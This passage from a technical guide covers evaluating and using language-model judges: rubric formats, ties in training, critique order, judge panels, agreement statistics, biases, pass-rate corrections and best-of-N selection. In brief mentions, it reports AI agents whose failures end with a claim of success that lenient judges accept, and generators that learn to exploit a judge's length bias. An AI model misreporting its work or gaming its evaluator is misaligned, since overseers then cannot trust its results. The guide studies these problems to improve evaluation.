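The experiments used two small generators, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or the larger GPT-OSS-20B. The training questions, about 17,000 in medicine and 16,000 in science, each had its own rubric. After training, each generator was tested in its subject on 500 questions held back from the training collection and on an outside benchmark (HealthBench for medicine, ResearchQA for science). A still larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the answers against the rubrics.

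Two generators, two judges and four tests make 16 comparisons for each change. The table shows how often each change beat the standard call and the average difference in test scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Change to the standard call | Better in | Average change, 3B judge | Average change, 20B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 10 of 16 | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| No critique | 8 of 16 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
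| Critique after the verdict | 12 of 16 | +1.8 | about 0 |
| All criteria in one call | 6 of 16 | −1.2 | −0.4 |

The differences are small, and many are within the variation between repeated runs. Ratings won 10 of the 16 comparisons, which is weak evidence because a fair coin would come up heads at least 10 times in 16 tosses 23% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the 20B judge, where ratings won seven of eight comparisons. They won only three of eight with the 3B judge, which may not have been able to use a fine scale well.

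All of these generators were also small. Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests with a 7-billion-parameter model as both generator and judge. Ratings did better in three of four comparisons, and putting all the criteria in one call did better in two. Placing the critique after the verdict did better in three but worse in the fourth by 3.5 points, more than its three gains combined. Even this model is much smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose answers may differ in subtler ways. The final grader was also a model working from rubrics, so the experiments can't show whether people would have preferred the resulting answers.

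### Ties

Ratings may help because yes-or-no verdicts hide differences between answers. Suppose two drafts of the street essay both address the shopkeepers' objection, one in half a sentence and the other with sales figures from a town that closed its high street. Both would get a yes. With four equally weighted criteria, yes-or-no verdicts allow five different totals, while ratings from 0 to 10 allow 41.

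These experiments use GRPO, a training method in which the generator writes eight answers to each question and learns from the differences in their scores. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, six answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. The six equal scores produce ties in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, or 54%. The scores can steer the generator away from the two worst answers, but they don't show which of the other six is best. If all eight answers tie, the generator learns nothing from them and the computing time is wasted.

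Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of generator, judge and subject. But the share of ties can't fully explain how well a generator trains. In the early steps of one medical run, GPT-OSS-20B judged Qwen3-1.7B's answers without writing critiques. It tied 69% of pairs, compared with 35% in the standard format, and 39% of groups had no differences at all. The generator trained with this format still did as well as the one trained with the standard format on both medical tests.

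### Accurate verdicts and useful ones

More accurate verdicts did not always train better generators. Zhang and colleagues checked the judges' verdicts against the combined verdicts of three stronger models. In all four combinations of generator and subject, GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate when it gave ratings than when it answered yes or no, yet its ratings usually trained better generators. The accuracy figures are not quite comparable, but the scoring if anything favored ratings, because a rating one point off earned 90% credit while a wrong yes or no earned none.

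A judge that is slightly wrong about every answer can still rank them correctly, and training depends mostly on the ranking. A decision such as whether to merge a patch depends more on the accuracy of the individual verdict. The best format for training may therefore not be the best for approving finished work.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how stable the verdicts were by repeating each call five times and by telling the judge to be stricter or more lenient. Ratings were more stable than yes-or-no verdicts in seven of eight combinations. This could help training, since random changes in the scores would push the generator in random directions. But ratings again get partial credit for near misses, which probably accounts for some of their advantage.

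### Critique before or after the verdict

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, asking the judge for a verdict and then a critique did best, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 settings, compared with asking for the critique first or for no critique. Language models write from left to right, so a critique can influence the verdict only if it comes first. The researchers suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then follow it to the wrong verdict. Their results fit this explanation, since the 3B judge benefited from deciding first and the 20B judge did not.

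The explanation doesn't account for why asking for a critique after the verdict also beat asking for none in 12 of 16 comparisons. In both cases, the judge had written nothing before deciding. Perhaps a judge decides differently when its instructions require a justification, but the experiments don't test this.

Other evidence on whether judges should reason before giving a verdict is mixed. *RubricEval* (2026), which tests judges on individual criteria, found them more reliable when they reasoned. Landesberg found that asking a judge to think step by step before scoring lowered its accuracy from 39% to 35% on 300 prompts and made it write about 45 times as much text. A developer can test both orders, reasoning first and verdict first, on a small set of human-labelled work. If the generator will use the critique to revise, the judge has to write one in either order. In seven of Zhang and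 colleagues' eight settings, critiques written after the verdict supported it more often, as expected when the judge is justifying a decision it has already made.

### One criterion at a time or all together

Putting all the criteria in one call saves money. The modest training run described earlier produced 76,800 answers, so judging seven criteria separately for each would take 537,600 calls instead of 76,800. But when criteria share a call, the verdict on one can depend on which others are included, a problem that *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls rubric interference. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls by default because of the halo effect, long known in human raters, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others.

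In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, batching harmed the weaker 3B judge most. With batching, it answered yes more often at every position in the list, especially in the early and middle parts. On Qwen3-1.7B's science answers, the share of tied pairs rose from 26% to 64%. The 20B judge's results changed much less.

*RubricEval* also found separate calls more reliable. But *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of twelve judges, found the opposite when judges had to give reasons. Separate calls then scored 3.0 points lower on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each type of verdict equal weight. Without reasons, the difference was only 0.2 points. The results may conflict because some criteria are easier to apply when the judge can see what the others cover. With a strong judge, it is probably sensible to batch criteria to reduce the number of calls, provided that a sample of separate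 calls gives much the same verdicts.

### Asking again

A judge can give different verdicts on the same draft, so a developer may repeat the call and take the majority. This helps only if the judge is usually right about that draft. Taking the majority of five independent calls raises an 80% chance of a correct verdict to 94%, but it lowers a 20% chance to 6%.

Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Becoming Experienced Judges*, had GPT-4.1 choose between pairs of answers to questions about images. Taking the majority of five votes raised accuracy from 80.8% to 82.8% on one benchmark and lowered it from 62.9% to 62.7% on another, at five times the cost. Concentrating the effort on doubtful cases helped more. In their method, the judge sees each pair in both orders and, if its verdict changes, writes new instructions for that case using lessons it noted from earlier difficult ones. The share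 of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose from 53% to 65% on the harder benchmark, compared with 54% for majority voting, and from 75% to 81% on the other, compared with 77%. The method cost 3.9 times as much as a single call. It can't help where the judge makes the same mistake in both orders, because only a changed verdict triggers new instructions.

The same way of saving calls works for scores. Landesberg found that averaging five scores for each of four answers raised the rate of correct choices from 48.4% to 51.4%, mostly by breaking ties. In a simulation on the same 500 prompts, repeating the call only for the top two answers when their scores were close reached 51.0% with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

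### Panels of judges

Several different models might correct one another's mistakes, but only if they make different ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item. To estimate the number of independent votes on the panel, Kohli applied to judges the same fraction that Shen and colleagues use to discount overlapping criteria. The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel counted as 2.18 independent votes. Five judges already provide 1.96, and no number of similar judges could exceed 2.6. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, because their errors were almost as strongly correlated as those of models from the same company.

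The nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than its best member (71.8%). On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The judges' errors were correlated, which made their agreement weaker evidence that a verdict was correct. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. These tasks had a fixed set of possible answers, so the correlation may be different for essays or code.

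A panel can still help a developer who has no human labels and may not know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the main dataset, so the panel beat a randomly chosen judge by 4.5 points on average. Qian and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry model to estimate each judge's reliability from the comparisons alone, giving less weight to judges whose preferences don't fit a consistent ranking. This raised the correlation with human scores on news summaries from 0.494 to 0.505. The best of the eight judges reached 0.504 alone, but the method matched that without human labels. It can't correct a bias that most of the judges share, such as a preference for long answers, because those judges' preferences still fit a consistent ranking and the method rates them as reliable.

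A small panel of judges is therefore worth using when nobody has checked the judges against human labels, or when a person will review the drafts they disagree on. Once one judge has proved clearly better on a sample of human-labeled work, using that judge alone will usually cost less and do at least as well.

### Judges that gather evidence

Collecting more votes doesn't help when the verdict depends on a fact that none of the judges has seen. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a judge that looks for evidence before deciding. They gave three AI coding systems 55 small projects, such as training an image classifier, with 365 requirements in total. Three experts checked every requirement and then debated their disagreements until they agreed.

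For each requirement, the judge maps the project's files, finds and reads the relevant ones, and decides whether the project meets the requirement. It can also use a log of what the coding system did. On work by OpenHands, one of the coding systems, the judge agreed with the experts' consensus on 90% of requirements without the log. An ordinary model judge agreed on 60% without the log and 71% with it. Individual experts had agreed with the eventual consensus 86% of the time on average.

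Zhuge and colleagues added the components one at a time to see which mattered. A judge that only answered questions about the requirements reached 65%. Mapping the project raised this to 76%, reading files to 82%, and locating the right files to 90%. Access to the log added nothing for OpenHands, though it helped with the other two systems. They dropped a memory of past verdicts because one mistake could lead to others.

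The evidence-gathering judge cost $30.58 for the full evaluation, only slightly more than the ordinary judge's $29.63, because it read only the relevant material. It took about two hours, compared with 11 minutes for the ordinary judge. The experts took 86.5 hours, worth about $1,300. The delay is easy to accept for a final check on a patch but could slow a training run that needs hundreds of verdicts at every step.

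Tools make a judge slower, but they are worth using when a criterion requires information outside the submitted work, as with the accident figures in the street essay. A judge can decide whether the essay keeps the student's voice by reading the original and the revision, so a developer can send only the factual criteria to the judge with tools.

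## Checking the judge against people

A judge that gathers evidence and explains every verdict can still approve work that people would reject. To find out how often this happens, a developer needs people to evaluate some of the same work. Their time is scarce, and the judge is supposed to save it, so much of the method consists of learning as much as possible from a few human labels.

### Collecting labels

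For the street essay, a developer might collect 200 revisions and ask teachers to pass or fail each one. The sample should range from poor to excellent. If 95% of the revisions are good, a judge that passes everything will be right 95% of the time but useless in a loop. Many of the revisions should also come from the current generator, since those are the kind the judge will grade.

At least two teachers should read each revision independently, without seeing the judge's verdict. How often they agree with each other shows how much agreement to expect from the judge. A developer who rewrites the rubric after studying the disagreements needs newly labeled revisions for the final check, because the new rubric may fit only the original 200.

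It helps to collect human labels for individual criteria as well as for overall preference. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), pairs of human raters agreed on 246 of 396 overall comparisons (62%) and on 1,003 of 1,087 comparisons of a single attribute (92%). *JudgeProfile* classes 21 of its 23 cases as disagreement cases, so overall agreement is probably higher on ordinary work. The raters seem to have noticed the same differences but weighted them differently. A developer can settle that kind of disagreement by choosing the weights, whereas disagreement about a single criterion suggests that its wording is unclear. Software maintainers also disagree about which patches to accept (see the section on debugging).

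### Agreement and chance

Suppose a judge and a teacher each evaluate 100 essays, with these results:

| | Teacher passes | Teacher fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 60 | 20 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 15 |

They agree on 75 essays. But the judge passes 80% of the essays and the teacher 65%, so they would often agree even if their verdicts had nothing to do with each other. Both would pass an essay 0.80 × 0.65 = 52% of the time and both would fail it 0.20 × 0.35 = 7% of the time, which makes 59% in all. Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement exceeds this:

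kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.59) ÷ (1 − 0.59) = 0.39

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If a teacher passed 65 of 100 essays, a judge that passed all 100 would agree with the teacher 65% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

The judge errs mostly by passing bad essays, which the table shows but the 75% and 0.39 figures do not. It passes 60 of the 65 essays the teacher likes (92%), but also 20 of the 35 she rejects, a false-positive rate of 57%. In a loop that stops when the judge passes an essay, more than half of the bad essays would get through. With only 35 bad essays in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to a little over 70%, which is another reason to include plenty of bad work.

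### A fair human ceiling

Developers usually compare how closely the judge agrees with people to how closely people agree with one another. This can make the judge look better than it is, because its ratings are compared with the median of several people's ratings, while each person's ratings are compared with another individual's. The median smooths out individual quirks, so it is easier to match than one person's rating.

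In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) make the comparison fairer by treating each person in turn as the judge and comparing their ratings with the median of the others' ratings. They reanalysed published ratings of software work using Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but also handles rating scales and more than two raters. In one case, six people rated how well programmers' notes explained the reason for a code change, and GPT-4 was the judge. In another, nine students rated the readability of short pieces of code, and Mistral Large was the judge.

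| | People with one another | Judge with the median | Person with the median of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the change | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

Both judges score higher than people in the usual comparison, between the first two columns, but lower in the fair comparison, between the last two. The shortfalls are small enough to be due to chance.

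A judge can also seem better than people when researchers look only at the pieces people dispute. On summaries of code where the three human raters all gave different scores, the raters' agreement with one another was about zero, while GPT-4-turbo's agreement with their median score was 0.41 to 0.45. When He and colleagues put one of the human raters in the judge's place and used the disagreement between the other two to pick the disputed summaries, that person appeared to have a similar lead. Choosing pieces because certain raters disagree about them lowers those raters' measured agreement and makes anyone else look better by comparison, so the result is not evidence that a judge is better than a person.

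The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 still scored significantly below the fair human baseline on all nine measures in the study. He and colleagues reused prompts written for older judges without changing them, so a developer who adapted the prompts might get better results.

### Repeatable and valid verdicts

A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict when asked again, and valid if its verdicts measure what they are supposed to measure. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) gives the example of a judge that counts words, which would be perfectly reliable but not valid. Christodoulou and Wheadon run No More Marking, a company that organises writing assessments for schools. Its AI judges read two pupils' pieces and choose the better one, and a program combines thousands of these choices into a scale.

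The company's AI judges agree with each other more than human judges do, which is evidence that they are reliable. Christodoulou and Wheadon offer other evidence that they are valid. Two people choose the same piece of creative writing about 85% of the time, and the AI agrees with people 82–83% of the time. The AI's scores also rise as pupils get older, quickly at first and then more slowly, as earlier research on children's writing predicts.

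The largest comparison comes from No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*. Teachers made 133,983 choices among about 70,000 pieces by pupils in the first three years of secondary school, and the AI agreed with 83% of them. Most disagreements were close calls. On a scale of about 300 to 700 points, half involved pieces no more than 15 points apart, and only 324 involved a gap of more than 80. The company's staff read the largest disagreements and blamed human error, such as a teacher put off by bad handwriting. They were assessing their own product, but an outsider could check a gap that large between two pieces.

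The same company has found a fault that repeated judging can't fix. The AI transcribes a handwritten piece before judging it, and No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) reports that it sometimes improves the writing as it does so. The judge then gives a sound verdict on the improved text rather than on what the pupil wrote, and judging the same transcription again would probably give the same result.

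Results from university exams are less encouraging. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* compares the marks that Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave to psychology exam answers with the official marks at three British universities. When the models marked 100 essays again over five days, Gemini repeated its mark 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. The models' combined mark agreed much less closely with the human mark. A version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily was 0.61 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.33 at Manchester Metropolitan.

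The models also avoided extreme marks. On average, they marked essays that a person had given 75 several points lower, and essays that a person had given 50 several points higher. Averaging the three models' marks didn't help, because all three had the same tendency. In a feedback loop, a judge like this would understate the difference between a poor draft and an excellent one.

The format may partly explain the contrast with school writing. No More Marking first asked models to mark each piece separately, but abandoned the method because the models made baffling errors. A psychology exam also tests knowledge that pupils' stories don't require. Results differed widely even among three universities teaching the same subject, so a developer can't assume that another organisation's agreement figure will hold for their own essays or patches.

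### Testing for systematic errors

Random errors partly cancel out over many verdicts, but systematic errors push every revision in the same direction, and optimisation can amplify them, as a later section explains. Most tests for systematic errors change something that should not affect the verdict and count how often the verdict changes.

Showing the judge each pair twice, with the positions swapped, tests whether order affects its verdicts. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping changed 32% of the verdicts of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 12–15% of those of the stronger MiniMax models. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), where judges compared summaries and had to pick a winner, it changed 24% of verdicts for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

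When a judge's verdict changes after the two texts are swapped, the cause may be plain inconsistency rather than position bias. A developer can check by repeating the comparison in the same order and by seeing whether the changed verdicts favour one position. The bias was clear for Claude Haiku 4.5 in *BayesJudge* (2026), where 794 of its 908 order-dependent verdicts favoured the second text, one favoured the first, and the rest followed no clear pattern.

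Another common measure of position bias is how far the first answer's share of wins is from 50%. Across 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. A small gap can be misleading, because a judge's preferences for the first answer in some pairs and the second in others cancel out. Counting how often the verdict changes when the two answers are swapped avoids this problem.

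The order in which a judge sees two options can keep it from noticing a flaw it is able to find. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between a sound research design and a copy with a planted flaw. They often chose the sound one in only one of the two orders. In those cases, the more capable models' explanations for the correct choice identified the flaw more than 86% of the time, according to another model that had been told what it was. So most of their correct choices were not lucky guesses, and showing a judge both orders gives it two chances to notice the flaw.

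The test for length bias is to add harmless filler to an answer and see whether the judge rates it higher. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* used a fixed piece of padding and measured a length bias of 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

If a judge gives longer essays higher marks, the developer has to check whether people do too, because longer essays may be better. OpRaise found that essay length, varied vocabulary and complex sentences all predicted the models' marks to a small but significant extent, but had a mostly negligible relationship to human marks.

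In Eedi's *AI in Education #1*, Christodoulou says she would prefer a model with 80% agreement that ignored length to one with 95% agreement that relied on it, because the second "would degrade rapidly the minute people work out what it's doing". A generator can also learn to exploit that reliance on length during training.

**Model-written text.** Zheng and colleagues suggested in 2023 that judges may favour their own answers. To test for this, a developer can collect pairs in which people consider a human-written piece and a model-written one equally good, remove any sign of who wrote them, and count how often the judge picks the model's piece. A fair judge should pick it about half the time. Repeating the test with text from a different company's model shows whether the judge prefers its own style or machine prose in general. The section on writing covers cases where judges prefer AI prose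 to the work of experts.

**Leniency.** A lenient judge passes bad work more often than it fails good work. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on recordings of AI agents operating computers and found that wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, or about two to one for the strongest judges. The judges relied more on the agent's account of what it had done than on the screenshots, so they tended to miss failures that ended with a claim of success. Developers can test for this by adding such a claim to work they know failed.

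It is better to report the share of bad work a judge accepts and the share of good work it rejects than the ratio of the two error counts, which depends on how much bad work is in the sample. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that judges recognised good work reliably but missed much of the bad. Taking a majority vote among judges didn't solve the problem. Letting a minority veto a piece worked better, but the paper favours using human labels to estimate each judge's leniency and correct for it.

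A judge that lacks the right answer may accept a confident wrong one. Developers can test for this by having the judge evaluate work with known errors, both with and without a reference answer. If far more of the work passes without the reference, the judge was relying on how convincing the work sounded. Developers can also supply a deliberately wrong reference, as *Judging Against the Reference* did. If the verdicts stay the same, the judge is ignoring the reference and relying on what it learned in training.

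*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) gives an example of how a judge can overlook a problem when nothing prompts it to check. A model had written a pitch to investors for a tutoring company in China, a kind of business the country had banned in 2021. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the pitch 9.9 out of 10, and Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3. When the judges first had to write down relevant facts about the field, Claude identified the ban and lowered its score to 6.5, but Gemini still gave 9.9.

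The list of possible biases is much longer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) uses a catalogue that includes emotional language, the writer's supposed identity, and faulty reasoning that leads to a correct result. The same approach works for any feature a developer is worried about, provided that the two versions are equally good, which people can confirm by checking a few pairs.

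### When judges agree with one another

Agreement among several judges is much easier to measure than agreement with people. *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of magistrate-level legal work, had four models rank other models' performance. Their rankings were almost identical, with a concordance of 0.984 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper interprets this as a sign that the judges were responding to real differences in quality.

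Song and colleagues tested how far such agreement extends by having 32 models each complete 100 writing tasks. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored every text at 11 settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, making 105,600 evaluations in total. The judges' average scores for each model ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. On individual texts, the correlation was 0.72. A stricter measure, which also counts consistent differences in harshness between judges as disagreement, was 0.67.

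Averaging would produce most of the difference. If a judge's score for one text is typically off by two points and the errors are independent, its average over 100 texts will be off by only about 0.2. The models' average scores ran from 1.2 to 7.8, so errors that small rarely change the ranking. A feedback loop doesn't benefit from averaging over many texts, because it compares individual drafts.

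Agreement also tended to be lower for models that wrote better. Across the 32 models, the correlation between a model's average score and the judges' agreement on its texts was −0.51. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average score, and the stricter measure of agreement for its texts was only 0.38. One exception was the untuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had the lowest average score but also some of the lowest agreement.

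Song and colleagues argue that judges rely on polish, which lets them identify bad writing easily but not separate one polished text from another. A simpler explanation may be that when a model's texts are all about equally good, their scores lie close together, so the same amount of random error lowers the correlation more. Either way, the judges would give a loop less guidance as its drafts improve.

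The study also claims that much of the judges' agreement is an illusion based on shared habits. Its evidence is that agreement fell when each judge wrote its own rubric using its knowledge of the field. But judges with different rubrics measure different things, so some fall was inevitable. On DeepSeek-R1's texts, the correlation was 0.22 with independent rubrics and rose to 0.54 when the judges only had to use the same five headings. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which scores were closer to the truth. It does show that a shared rubric can produce agreement whether or not the rubric is any good.

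### Correcting a pass rate

Agreement with people doesn't guarantee an accurate average either. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time can still put a model's pass rate as much as 15 points too high or too low. In the worst case, it could rank two models in the wrong order even if their true pass rates were almost 30 points apart.

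If the developer knows how often the judge is wrong about good and bad work, the average can be corrected. Suppose the judge passes 60% of a large batch of essays. On human-labelled essays, it was right about 90% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that two epidemiologists, Rogan and Gladen, published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

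true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + accuracy on bad work − 1) ÷ (accuracy on good work + accuracy on bad work − 1)

= (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.50

Of 100 essays, 50 are good and 50 are bad. The judge passes 45 of the good ones and 15 of the bad ones, for a total of 60.

This judge overestimates the share of good essays when the true share is below 75% and underestimates it when the true share is above 75%. It also shrinks every real change by a factor of 0.60, the denominator of the fraction. If training raises the share of good essays from 20% to 40%, the judge's pass rate rises from 42% to 54%, so a 20-point gain looks like 12 points. For a judge barely better than chance, the denominator is close to zero, so small mistakes in the estimated error rates cause large errors in the corrected share.

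The human labels limit how accurate the corrected figure can be. With 100 good and 100 bad essays labelled, the 95% margin of error in this example is about 9 points either way, however many essays the judge reads. If the developer had ignored the judge and asked people to label 200 randomly chosen essays, the margin would have been about 7 points.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge does better than the people alone. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad work, it has to be right at least 85% of the time, and even then it does better only when about half the work is good. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Zheng and colleagues' chatbot website met this condition, but GPT-4.1 mini met it on an easier benchmark.

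The correction is useful in a loop because the developer can label a sample once, measure the judge's error rates, and reuse them after every round of training, even though the share of good essays keeps changing. This works only if the error rates stay the same, and Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that they can differ greatly between generators. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions, with Gemma 4 31B as one of the judges. The denominator of the correction was 0.64 for one model's answers and 0.67 for the other's in mathematics, but 0.18 and 0.53 in biology.

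Using one model's error rates to correct both can then make the comparison less accurate. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, the corrected result favoured the wrong model with high confidence. After hundreds of training steps, a generator is in effect a different model, with different tendencies and perhaps different mistakes, so its developer should label some of its recent work before trusting the old error rates.

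### Making a few labels go further

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a small number of human labels with many verdicts from a judge. It doesn't estimate separate error rates for good and bad work. It measures how far off the judge is on average and subtracts that:

estimate = judge's pass rate on the large batch − (judge's pass rate on the labelled sample − people's pass rate on the labelled sample)

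Suppose the judge passes 60% of 10,000 essays. People label 200 others chosen at random from the same source and pass 102 of them, or 51%. The judge passes 124 of those 200, or 62%, so its pass rate is 11 points too high. People would therefore pass an estimated 60 − 11 = 49% of the 10,000 essays. This is slightly lower than 51% because the judge passed a larger share of the labelled sample than of the large batch, which suggests that the sample happened to be slightly better than average.

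One refinement is to multiply the judge's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to minimize the margin of error. If the judge's verdicts have little to do with people's, the weight is near 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. The table compares the methods for the same judge as before, assuming half the essays are good. The margins of error come from the variance formulas in Lee and colleagues, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), and Dorner and colleagues. This calculation assumes the judge has read so many essays that only the 200 human labels limit the precision.

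| Use of 200 human labels | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|
| Correct the judge's error rates | ± 8.9 points |
| People alone | ± 6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 6.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | ± 5.5 points |

The last method, prediction-powered inference, makes 200 labels as informative as 320, but the labelled sample has to resemble the work being measured. If the developer labelled essays from an early round, when 30% were good, and 60% are good now, the judge's average error has changed even if its error rates on good and bad essays haven't. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased in this situation, while the older correction isn't. Prediction-powered inference therefore suits a fresh sample taken at each checkpoint, and the older correction suits reused labels if those two error rates are stable.

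*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents a software library for these methods, describes better ways to choose which cases people label. For example, people can label more of the cases where the judge is unsure, as long as the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling. The paper also warns that a confidence interval is valid only if the sample size is fixed in advance. A developer who keeps adding labels until the result looks convincing will draw false conclusions more often than the interval's stated error rate.

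### How many labels a judge can save

In the example, the judge made each human label worth 1.6. Dorner and colleagues prove that there is a ceiling on this figure, whatever the method. When verdicts are pass or fail and the labelled sample is random, no unbiased estimate can make each label worth more than

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. They then show that if the judge agrees with people no more often than the model being judged produces good work, and is at least as accurate as a coin toss, ρ² can't exceed one half. Each label is then worth at most two, so a developer who needed 1,000 human labels without the judge still needs at least 500 with it, even if the judge reads a million answers.

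For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge is wrong about 10 of the 100. At best, the judge catches all 10 bad answers and wrongly fails 10 good ones, so an answer it fails is as likely to be good as bad. Here ρ² is 0.44 and each label is worth 1.8. If the judge's 10 mistakes had instead been passing the 10 bad answers, it would have passed everything, and its verdicts would have been worth nothing despite 90% agreement.

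The limit applies where judging is about as hard as doing the task. If judging is easier, the limit rises. A judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model could make each label worth up to eight. The number of people a developer needs therefore depends partly on whether judging is easier than producing, which is disputed, as the first section describes. A strong judge can also save more labels when it evaluates a weak model. Dorner and colleagues found savings above a factor of two only when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge, savings stayed below two for every model it judged in MT-Bench.

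The theorem is about estimating how good a model is on average. A judge that saves few human labels in that task can still be useful for choosing between drafts or finding faults to revise, which don't require an unbiased average. But a developer who wants to know whether the loop has produced a better generator will still need roughly the same order of magnitude of human labels as before.

### Who grades in practice

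How much grading people still do varies with the stakes and the difficulty of the work. No More Marking recommends that AI make 90% of the judgments and teachers 10%, but lets each school choose the split. The teachers' judgments continually check the AI's.

*GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of tasks from real occupations, bases its main results on experts who compare pieces of work without knowing whether a person or a model produced them. Each comparison takes over an hour on average, so 200 would take one expert at least five working weeks. The benchmark also has an experimental automated grader, which agrees with the experts 66% of the time. This is close to the 71% rate at which the experts agree with one another, but that rate is itself low. The two percentages also don't show whether the grader's errors favour a particular kind of work.

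*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects and has human evaluators compare the results with what a paid professional delivered. The evaluators judge whether a client would accept the work, and they may need to open a design file or watch a video to the end to decide.

Expert panels are hard to reassemble. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts grade models' answers to business decisions, notes that the original experts may no longer be available when new models appear, and that a different group would give different numbers. Developers can reuse the old work and its labels to test new judges, but they need new labels for work from new generators.

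*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) had expert scores for 15 of its 54 sets of code-quality tests, and used a model calibrated against those experts to label the other 39. As the paper acknowledges, most of its agreement figures therefore measure how well a judge agrees with another model. Those figures can't reveal a bias that both models share, so it makes sense to report the judge's accuracy separately on the 15 sets with expert scores, where such a bias could show up.

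## Selecting and revising drafts with the judge's feedback

A developer who knows how often the judge is wrong can start using its verdicts to improve the work. The two simplest loops leave the generator unchanged, so they work even with a commercial model that the developer can't retrain. In best-of-N, the generator writes several drafts and the system keeps the one the judge scores highest. In a revision loop, the generator rewrites a draft in response to the judge's critique.

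### Best-of-N selection

For the street essay, best-of-N could work like this:

1. The developer chooses N, say 16, to fit the budget.
2. The generator revises the student's essay 16 times, with enough randomness that the results differ.
3. The judge scores each result against the rubric.
4. The system keeps the one with the highest score. If several tie for first place, the judge compares those directly.
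5. The process stops after 16 drafts. To save money, the developer can instead stop at the first draft that scores above a fixed mark.

The drafts don't depend on one another, so the generator can write them all at once. But selection can't add anything that every draft lacks, so if none of the 16 addresses the objection about traffic past the school, the winner won't either.

The gain from selecting among drafts depends on how much their quality varies and how well the judge can tell them apart. Suppose the drafts' true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 60 points and a standard deviation of 8. The best of 16 drafts would on average be 1.77 standard deviations above that average, so a perfect judge would typically pick a draft of about 74 points.

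A real judge's score is the true quality plus an error. Suppose the errors are random and vary as much as the quality does. The scores then have twice the variance of the quality, so their standard deviation is √2 times as large, and the winner's score will be about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 standard deviations of quality above average, or 80 points. Only half of the variance in scores comes from quality, so on average only half of the winner's lead is real. Its true quality is therefore 1.25 standard deviations above average, or 70 points, and its score overestimates its quality by ten points.

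In general,

expected gain = ρ × m × s

where s is the standard deviation of quality among the drafts, m is how many standard deviations the best of N lies above the average, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality. A perfect judge has a ρ of 1, and the judge in the example has 1/√2, or 0.71. The table gives the gain in standard deviations, with a much weaker judge for comparison.

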